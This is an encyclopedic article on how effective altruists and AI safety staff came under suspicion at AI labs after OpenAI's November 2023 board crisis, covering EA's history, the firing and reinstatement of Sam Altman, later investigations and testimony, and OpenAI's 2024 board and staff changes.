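# Suspicion of effective altruists and AI safety staff at AI labs since November 2023

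## Effective altruism, the safety community and the AI labs before November 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and social movement whose adherents use evidence and reason to work out how their money and time can do the most good, and try to act on the answer. Its donors funded much of the early research into the dangers of advanced AI, and many adherents took jobs at the companies building the technology, especially OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days. Critics blamed the movement, and ties to it have been a liability at AI companies since.

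*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates the movement to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. It is a careers advice charity named after the hours an average person works in a lifetime. The two organisations needed a joint name and voted that year for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the term "effective altruism" soon spread beyond the organisation.

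EA has no membership roll. People belong by taking the pledge, going to the conferences, posting on the forum, working for one of the charities, or saying that they belong. Forlini cites a 2024 survey on the movement's own forum in which respondents were 32 years old on average and about 69% male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning.

### How AI became one of its main causes

Much of the movement's reasoning rests on expected value, which means multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be and preferring the option with the highest total. The journalist Karen Hao describes an early example in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of a 2025 book on OpenAI. In 2013 MacAskill compared a graduate who goes to work for a good charity with one who takes a well-paid, morally doubtful job and gives the money away. If the donor can pay for two charity workers, at charities ten times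 as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, the donor does twenty times as much good. If half the good the graduate would have done would have happened anyway, the ratio doubles to forty. MacAskill thought these figures conservative and Hao calls them arbitrary, but the conclusion, "earn to give", became one of the movement's best-known slogans.

Adherents choose problems by a similar method. They look for ones that are, in the movement's phrase, "important, neglected, and tractable" (quoted in Fortune, 2024), meaning large in scale, short of money and people, and open to progress at reasonable cost. By 2018, MacAskill and others had converged on three causes: global health, factory farming, and existential risks, meaning events that could wipe out humanity. The existential risks included rogue AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

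Effective altruists can rank AI as a high priority even if they think disaster unlikely. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. Longtermists, the effective altruists who give great weight to future generations, would put the figure far higher. In *Effective obfuscation*, a late 2023 essay in Citation Needed, the technology critic Molly White objects that such reasoning lets a person justify almost anything. The objection has some force for AI, because nobody can measure the probability on which the calculation depends. But people who decline to estimate the risk tend in practice to treat it as zero.

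The argument attracted funding. The main donor was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which grew out of a 2011 partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. By the estimates in *Gods and Demons*, funding for EA-backed AI safety research passed $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years.

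### The safety community, and what counts as an EA tie

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Only some of them came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), though outsiders often treat "effective altruist" and "AI safety researcher" as the same thing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is based, was studying the problem, then under another name, before EA had a name. MIRI belongs to a neighbouring "rationalist" community that gathers on the forum LessWrong. White goes further, arguing that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists, and names researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. She is counting a much wider group than the safety community, including people with no interest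 in extinction scenarios, so her claim does not show what share of the labs' safety staff were effective altruists.

The phrase "EA ties" is looser still. It can mean any of four things:

- the person calls themselves an effective altruist;
- the person has worked for an EA organisation or taken its money;
- the person has family or social links to the movement;
- the person merely holds beliefs common in EA, such as the belief that AI could end humanity.

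Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had professional and personal ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that he was one of its technical advisers. At the time, he lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and later married her. Hao describes Amodei as taking very seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. However, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that neither he nor Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

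So a hostile reporter and a company spokesman could give opposite answers about Amodei without either of them lying. Shared belief is the weakest of the four grounds for linking someone to EA, because it applies to nearly everyone who has ever worried about the dangers of AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, written days after the November 2023 crisis. Lovely pointed out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking both worried about superintelligent machines, and nobody calls them EA sympathisers.

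### Open Philanthropy's seat on the OpenAI board

The disclosure about Amodei's household accompanied a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2017. It would give OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old, $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, jointly with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the broader partnership.

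Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the research it was funding. It wanted to work closely with a laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers, and only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to qualify. It thought such a company could employ safety researchers and make their concerns respectable, and that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the company would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and on the policy problems ahead.

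When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI as broadly as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might turn out to be the wrong way to reduce risk, for example if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement with OpenAI, but said further disagreements would not surprise it.

The OpenAI grant was far larger than the funder's other grants in the field. In October 2017 MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, one eighth of what OpenAI got, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI had little need for the money and was instead gaining the standing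 of a safety project backed by a respected safety funder. On this reading, each organization influenced the other, and OpenAI may have gained more from the deal.

It is hard to establish what Karnofsky's board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy's first question for its follow-up was whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. People close to the matter later said that Karnofsky's role was to keep safety and governance on the agenda and press the other leaders to spend time on them, but no one can show what the board would have done without him. The grant did leave a public document in which a funder close to EA explained how it meant to influence a leading AI company from the inside.

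### Lab jobs and the founding of Anthropic

The movement also influenced the labs through the people who went to work there. By expected-value reasoning, one careful person in the right post at a leading lab might do more good than a large donation, and 80,000 Hours steered readers who were worried about AI towards such posts. Hao found that people on EA and AI safety forums also urged one another to join the major labs and shape their course, especially labs that seemed short of safety "watchdogs", like OpenAI and DeepMind. *Gods and Demons* is a critic's account, and Hao gives no count of how many people took the advice. But the advice was public, and so was its aim of changing how the labs behaved. People who later accused safety staff of joining labs on behalf of an outside movement could point to this advice, though someone could have followed it with no closer tie to the movement than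 having read a careers website.

Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff left, and seven former employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Gods and Demons*, they disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the danger that AI could devastate civilisation. Dario Amodei also distrusted Altman personally, over a lack of openness about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. Anthropic presented itself as the company that put safety first.

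Anthropic also drew on the same circle of donors. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who gives to EA causes, led its first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's richest young supporter, led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022. *Time* magazine later found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, as Scribner notes. When Dario and Daniela Amodei decline the EA label, they are therefore speaking for themselves, not for the people who built or funded the company in its first two years.

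### FTX and effective accelerationism

The movement's reputation had already suffered badly in November 2022, a year before the OpenAI crisis, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried, who co-founded FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, was a physics student at MIT when, by his account, MacAskill persuaded him over lunch to earn to give. Early in 2022 Bankman-Fried announced the FTX Future Fund, which was to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, by the end of the year. After the collapse, a jury convicted him of fraud, and he received a 25-year sentence.

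The movement had some warning about Bankman-Fried. Obsolete recounts that in April 2018 a group of early Alameda employees, themselves close to EA, tried to force him out over dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power to do it and resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he remained a trustee of its US branch until 2019.

After the collapse, Hao writes, EA went out of fashion in the technology industry as quickly as it had come in, and many people dropped the label. No one seems to have counted how many did. Allegations of sexual harassment in the movement's Bay Area circles had already done damage. Hao adds that the friendships, the vocabulary and the concern about AI all survived. Someone who stopped calling themselves an effective altruist in December 2022 might well have had the same employer, housemates and opinions about AI as in October.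 From then on, disavowing EA was weak evidence about a person's other ties, and it was natural even for someone with nothing to hide.

Meanwhile, effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, had emerged as a rival to EA. It began largely as a joke mocking EA but became a serious belief that technological progress is good and that people have a moral duty to make it as fast as possible. Its supporters called their opponents "doomers" and "decels" (short for decelerationists). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the most prominent case for these ideas in October 2023, a month before the OpenAI crisis, in a manifesto praising the "techno-capital machine". In Citation Needed's summary, Andreessen considered people who put guardrails around AI no better than murderers, since they might delay lifesaving inventions.

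When e/acc emerged, people began sorting everyone in AI into two camps, accelerationists and effective altruists. Some saw OpenAI and Anthropic as representing the two sides, while others thought the two sides were competing over OpenAI. White thought this division was misleading because both camps assume that artificial general intelligence is close, and effective altruists also want to build it, only more slowly. It also leaves out researchers who study the harm AI does now. But the division was simple, and it was already familiar when OpenAI's board acted in November 2023.

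On Bari Weiss's podcast Honestly in spring 2023, Altman expressed "love and appreciation for all of the doomers", because he thought that talking about the dangers made society more likely to handle them well. He agreed with the spirit of an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but disagreed with almost everything about its mechanics. He said Yudkowsky was as good as anyone at thinking about AI safety "in a vacuum", but that theory without hands-on work on real systems had failed. He told Weiss that he owned no shares in OpenAI and that its board could replace him.

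OpenAI's board was already a sensitive subject before the crisis, and the company had stated that none of its directors were effective altruists. Obsolete dismissed the claim because two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had extensive connections to the movement. The statement was defensible only if "effective altruist" meant someone who used that label.

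## The attempt to remove Sam Altman, and why effective altruism was blamed

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked for the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to humanity, not to investors or staff. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive.

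### Five days in November

On Friday, 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman then resigned as president. The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it and that it had lost confidence in him, but gave no example. According to The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, "chaos, speculation, and gossip" filled the gap.

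Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Sutskever later said that on Saturday the directors heard a proposal to merge with Anthropic, but no merger followed. By Sunday Murati and two other senior executives were pressing the board to resign and bring Altman back, Fortune (2023) reported. Altman was in the building that day and was open to returning if the existing directors left. The directors agreed in principle to step down and began vetting their replacements, but would not formally resign. The talks failed that night. The board named another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered Altman a job running an AI research lab.

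On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his later testimony that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The letter shows how little support the directors had inside the company, but it is poor evidence of whether Altman had been honest with them, since few of the signers could have known what he told the board.

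Late on Tuesday, 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

### Which directors had EA ties

Reporters counted the effective altruists on the old board and reached different totals. Roberts (2023) wrote in the Fortune newsletter *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* that "at least two" members, Toner and McCauley, had ties to the movement. The news start-up Semafor counted three by adding D'Angelo, and described Sutskever's views as generally sympathetic to EA. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* linked the movement to all four directors who had dismissed Altman.

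The totals differ because the reporters were counting different things. The four directors had these ties:

| Director | Reported tie | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy; wrote a post for an EA website in 2020 | Worked for an EA organisation |
| Tasha McCauley | Member of the UK board of Effective Ventures, which funds the Centre for Effective Altruism | Helped to run an EA organisation |
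| Adam D'Angelo | Worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and sits on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana | Business link to an EA donor |
| Ilya Sutskever | Believed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous | Shared belief |

Toner and McCauley had substantial ties to effective altruism, but the case for linking D'Angelo to the movement is much weaker. Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, asked long-standing effective altruists about D'Angelo, and none thought he was one of them. Lovely also searched the movement's main forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Semafor said that D'Angelo had echoed EA concerns about AI, but gave no links to support this.

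Sutskever was intensely concerned about AI, but he seems to have come to that concern independently of effective altruism. Roberts, citing The Atlantic, reports that Sutskever led staff in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party and burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share human goals. Roberts could not say whether Sutskever was an effective altruist. Under a stricter test, which counts only people who had worked for or helped to run an EA organisation, two board members were effective altruists. They made up a third of the board and half of the majority that dismissed Altman.

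Shortly before the crisis, OpenAI had denied that its directors were linked to effective altruism. When VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked about their connections, a spokesman said, "None of our board members are effective altruists," according to The Daily Beast. Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* reported the denial and mocked it, citing Toner's post and McCauley's seat at Effective Ventures. Nobody has shown, however, that Toner or McCauley was calling herself an effective altruist in 2023.

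OpenAI later took more interest in these connections. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and part of the record is public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether Toner and Holden Karnofsky had been associated with Open Philanthropy, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association and confirmed the marriage. His lawyer objected that the questions were a waste of time. OpenAI had wanted to look independent of the movement in 2023, but by 2025 it had a reason to suggest that Toner, a director who had helped to dismiss Altman, was close to a competitor.

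### The quarrels that came first

By the autumn of 2023, several directors had left the board in quick succession, for unrelated reasons, leaving Altman and Brockman with two of the six votes. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year but had considered it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

Every new appointment could therefore decide who controlled the company. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025), a summary that seems to draw on the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, describes a long deadlock over appointments. Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky the company's models were, and wanted a colleague with safety expertise, but Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked the candidates. The summary names one as "Aaya Kotra from Open Philanthropy",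 evidently Ajeya Cotra, who worked there on the risks of advanced AI.

The deadlock fits Sutskever's account of a divided board. Cotra's candidacy is less certain, because the only source is a second-hand summary that misspells both her name and McCauley's. If the report is right, it is among the better evidence for EA's critics, since directors with EA ties would have been trying to appoint someone from the movement's largest funder. Altman and Brockman would also have had an ordinary reason to refuse, because another independent director would have made it easier to outvote them.

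The other quarrel was over a paper Toner co-wrote, published in October 2023, that judged Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman was furious, according to Fortune's (2024) report on a podcast interview Toner gave that May. Toner said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. According to press reports, the alleged lie was that McCauley wanted Toner gone. Toner also said the directors were seriously discussing dismissing Altman by then, so in her account the episode confirmed their existing distrust.

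Sutskever's testimony supports part of this account and complicates another part. He testified that he found Toner's paper "a strange thing for her to do" and close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and supported the idea at least once. A few weeks later, he voted with her to dismiss Altman. If effective altruism had united the four directors as a faction, he would probably not have supported removing Toner so soon before the vote.

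### The case against effective altruism

Vinod Khosla, who described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, made the best-known accusation. In an opinion article for The Information, published before Altman was reinstated, he blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and its misapplication. He thought the best companies follow their founders' vision, and that directors with impressive titles can wrongly believe they understand innovation. He cited Toner's title as an example without naming her. He warned that the board might have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

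Others used terms from effective accelerationism (e/acc). Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. Many people repeated the charge without the "if". It became common among e/acc supporters to blame EA alone.

The accusation was a reasonable inference from what was public that weekend. Two directors had worked for or helped to run EA organisations. People in the movement commonly believed that AI could kill everyone, which gave them a motive to stop a chief executive who was releasing products quickly and raising billions. The board offered no other explanation that outsiders could check. The Daily Beast argued that the directors' actions made sense only in light of their ideology, and The Nation read the dismissal as a near-religious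 split between boldness and caution. By 22 November the Wall Street Journal had published *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023), whose full title also blames that belief for the "blowup" at OpenAI.

The circumstances made the accusation easy to believe. FTX had collapsed exactly a year earlier, and Roberts opened his newsletter by noting that both scandals involved a founder named Sam. Many people in the industry already divided AI into accelerationists and effective altruists. OpenAI's denial also made the directors' ties look like something the company had hidden. In a podcast interview, *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (Greenberg, 2025), Toner said that within hours the public had settled on a story about "safety versus progress" and a frightened board that was "not at all connected to reality". She accepted that people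 were frustrated by how little the directors had explained, but she called the reasons long, complicated and not very interesting.

The inference that ideology motivated the dismissal was weak because it relied on the board's silence, which left ideology as the best available explanation. Since then, the directors, their critics and several senior employees have given accounts of the dismissal, some of them under oath.

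### The directors' reasons and the WilmerHale review

In a second statement that weekend, the board added that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company as it was required to do. Neither statement mentioned extinction or the speed of development.

OpenAI's new board set up a special committee under Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners.

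WilmerHale also found that the board's original announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The directors had thought they were easing internal management problems and had not expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved too fast for a full inquiry, and had not warned important stakeholders or given Altman a chance to respond.

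These findings are strong evidence against the EA explanation, with some reservations. OpenAI published a summary but not the underlying evidence, and the committee that commissioned the review represented the board that had replaced Toner and McCauley. OpenAI also had an interest in a finding that safety had played no part in the dismissal, because it was about to sell ever more powerful AI models. But it could as easily have gained from a finding that ideologues had seized control, which WilmerHale did not make.

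Toner and McCauley agreed with the new board on this but on almost nothing else. Their joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), condemned "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight". In her podcast interview two months later, Toner gave examples of this behavior. She said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman did not tell the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as having no financial interest in the company. She also said that he gave them inaccurate information, on several occasions, about the company's few formal safety processes.

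The first two examples have innocent explanations. ChatGPT was a modest research release built on a model that had been available to developers for months. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name temporarily to save time, and that he had no personal investment in it. Toner acknowledged that Altman could always explain any one incident, but said that after years of such incidents the directors had stopped believing him.

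Toner and McCauley also argued in The Economist that companies like OpenAI could not be trusted to govern themselves, citing Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). Taylor and Summers replied that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found him very forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. The two sides disagreed about Altman's honesty, but both attributed his removal to his relationship with the board.

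### Sutskever's memo

The strongest evidence against the EA explanation is a 52-page memo on Altman that Sutskever wrote before the crisis, in the autumn of 2023, at the request of the outside directors. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had already told the directors this, and that he thought firing Altman was the appropriate response. He also testified that he sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and that he kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

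Neither Sutskever nor Murati, who supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, is known to have worked for an EA organisation. Sutskever had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023. He thought D'Angelo had probably asked for the memo, and recalled being asked whether he had screenshots. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that two effective altruists recruited the others. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Toner testified that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns.

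The memo does not prove its accusations. OpenAI's lawyer established that Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati and had not questioned several of the people he named, including the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented. Sutskever said he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Even if he was wrong, the memo is evidence of motive, because he wrote down these reasons before anyone had to defend the dismissal in public.

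### The 2026 trial

In a recorded deposition played to the jury in May 2026, Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also found him deceptive at times with her and others. Sutskever confirmed his memo. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time".

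Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the removal. The directors had cited "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and worries raised by senior staff, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Altman rejected all this on the stand and called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

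Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so it would have helped their case to show that fear for AI safety lay behind Altman's dismissal. One of their experts, the law professor David Schizer, answered questions assuming that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever's memo had covered the same episode, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through review.

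The former directors had reasons to play down ideology, because it had damaged their reputations. All four also had to justify a decision that had failed. But the dismissed directors, the board that replaced them and the executives who had complained about Altman gave similar accounts of the cause despite their opposing interests, and Sutskever had recorded the main accusation before the removal.

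### What remains of the charge

This evidence does not fit the strongest version of the accusation, that effective altruists dismissed Altman because they feared AI, but it fits several narrower claims better.

The votes of the EA-linked directors, Toner and McCauley, were necessary to remove Altman. If either had voted the other way, the board would have split three to three and he would have kept his job. The same was true of D'Angelo and Sutskever, so this does not make effective altruism the cause, but the movement's place on the board mattered. Karnofsky had earlier joined the board through Open Philanthropy's grant, and he left after his wife helped to launch Anthropic. Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that same year. One commentator has guessed that Karnofsky recommended her as his replacement.

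Beliefs about AI risk probably also affected how seriously the directors took Altman's conduct. McCauley testified that she had growing doubts about whether the non-profit board was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". This is compatible with WilmerHale's statement that the decision did not arise from product safety concerns. A director could have had no complaint about any particular product and still have thought it intolerable to be misled about safety processes, because of what later products might do. Effective altruists often think this way about AI, but so did Sutskever, and so would anyone who took OpenAI's stated mission literally.

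Critics' strongest evidence is the directors' conduct after the dismissal. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it even more directly than that. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought she was plainly wrong that weekend. Her remark must have sounded indifferent to employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company. But it was a defensible reading of her job, because the board had a duty to humanity and none to shareholders.

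Sutskever also gave the fullest public account of the proposed merger with Anthropic. He said the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited about the idea, though they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very soon after they began. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner.

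This is Sutskever's memory, two years later, of an idea he had disliked. If it is accurate, then within a day or two of dismissing Altman the board was considering handing OpenAI to Anthropic, the company with the closest links to EA donors. That would have suited people who wanted a more cautious lab in charge, and it explains why OpenAI's lawyers asked about marriages and former employers. But the board also needed new leaders at once, and the Amodeis were former OpenAI executives who knew the technology and ran a rival. Sutskever had heard only speculation that Anthropic had contacted any director that month, and nothing in his testimony shows that the merger was planned before the dismissal.

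Semafor criticised effective altruism on grounds of competence, arguing that it was strangely detached from practical expertise and that its followers were "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". The board did handle the dismissal badly. WilmerHale criticised the process, Sutskever called it rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters", and even Zvi's *OpenAI #12*, which was sympathetic to the directors' complaints, accepted that they had "botched the firing". But it is harder to blame effective altruism for this. Lovely pointed out that half of the people who dismissed Altman held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. The board's worst mistake was misjudging how staff would react, and Sutskever, who had worked at OpenAI since its founding, made it too. He testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

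## OpenAI's new board, dismissals and safety departures in 2024

The deal that brought Altman back in November 2023 removed Toner and McCauley, the two directors who had worked for or helped to run EA organisations. Over the next year OpenAI filled its board with people from business and government, fired a safety researcher with long-standing EA ties, and disbanded the team it had set up to control future AI. These events could look like a clean-up to people who blamed EA for the crisis, or a purge to people who feared for AI safety. There is little direct evidence that suspicion of EA drove any of them, though in some cases other motives are almost as hard to prove.

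### Choosing the directors

Text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives on 21 November 2023, the last day of the crisis, record part of the bargaining over the new board. They became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The suit ended in May 2026, when a jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The first public version of the messages had the rejected candidates' names blacked out. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, published the names when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified.

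Altman was still negotiating his return and wanted to know which directors Microsoft could accept. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had sat on Amazon's board for 14 years. He told the court that this was because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors, GeekWire reported. The executives discussed about a dozen other people, most of whom had held senior posts at companies such as Xerox, Netflix and LinkedIn. One was Emilie Choi, the president of Coinbase, whose chief executive had just raised the possibility of an EA coup. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, recommended another as "solid, thoughtful, calm".

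When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He had wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. GeekWire's long excerpt of the exchange does not mention effective altruism.

The messages are good evidence of what Microsoft cared about, because its executives wrote them privately and in a hurry, with a large investment at risk. They are weaker evidence about Altman, who was also negotiating with the old board. As GeekWire noted, Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support his case, which was partly that Microsoft had too much power over the non-profit. A preference for experienced executives would also have kept most effective altruists off the board even if nobody objected to them, because the movement is young and few of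 its members have run a large company.

Altman eventually proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that the choice was too risky. Altman was unenthusiastic too, but wrote that he would accept it: "it's bullshit but i want to save this". The proposal kept D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman and whom Semafor had linked to EA. Altman needed a deal with the outgoing directors, so keeping D'Angelo may have been a concession to them. Still, the proposal suggests that Altman was not trying to remove every director with a rumoured EA link.

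### The directors who joined

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published the results of the WilmerHale review, named three new directors and returned Altman to the board (OpenAI, 2024). It described the three as experienced in leading global organisations and dealing with regulators. Reuters' *Factbox-Who are OpenAI's new board members?* (2024) described the expansion as an effort to move past Altman's ouster. Two more directors joined later in the year.

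| Director | Joined | Background | Reported tie to EA or the safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | None |
| Larry Summers | November 2023 | Former US Treasury secretary | None |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | None |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | None |
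| Fidji Simo | March 2024 | Chief executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company | None |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general who led the National Security Agency | None |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Researches AI safety |

Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in the November messages, came closest to EA's interests, because she had worked at the Gates Foundation, which spends heavily on global health. But the foundation is older than the EA movement, and a job there is not an EA tie. Most of the other posts OpenAI listed for the March appointees were on company boards, including those of Pfizer, Paramount and Shopify. Kolter was the only newcomer from AI safety research. He studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave and how to prevent it. That work makes him part of the safety community but does not by itself connect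 him with EA.

OpenAI lost two directors with EA careers and gained seven outsiders without them. Suspicion of EA could explain this change, but so could the ordinary caution of a company that had nearly collapsed under an inexperienced board. Nadella's testimony directly supports the second explanation. The best support for suspicion is indirect. Before the crisis, OpenAI denied that any director was an effective altruist, which suggests that the company already found the label awkward.

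### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information relied on one unnamed person and could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, co-led by Ilya Sutskever, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The Information called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever and said the dismissals were among the first staffing changes to become public since Altman regained his board seat.

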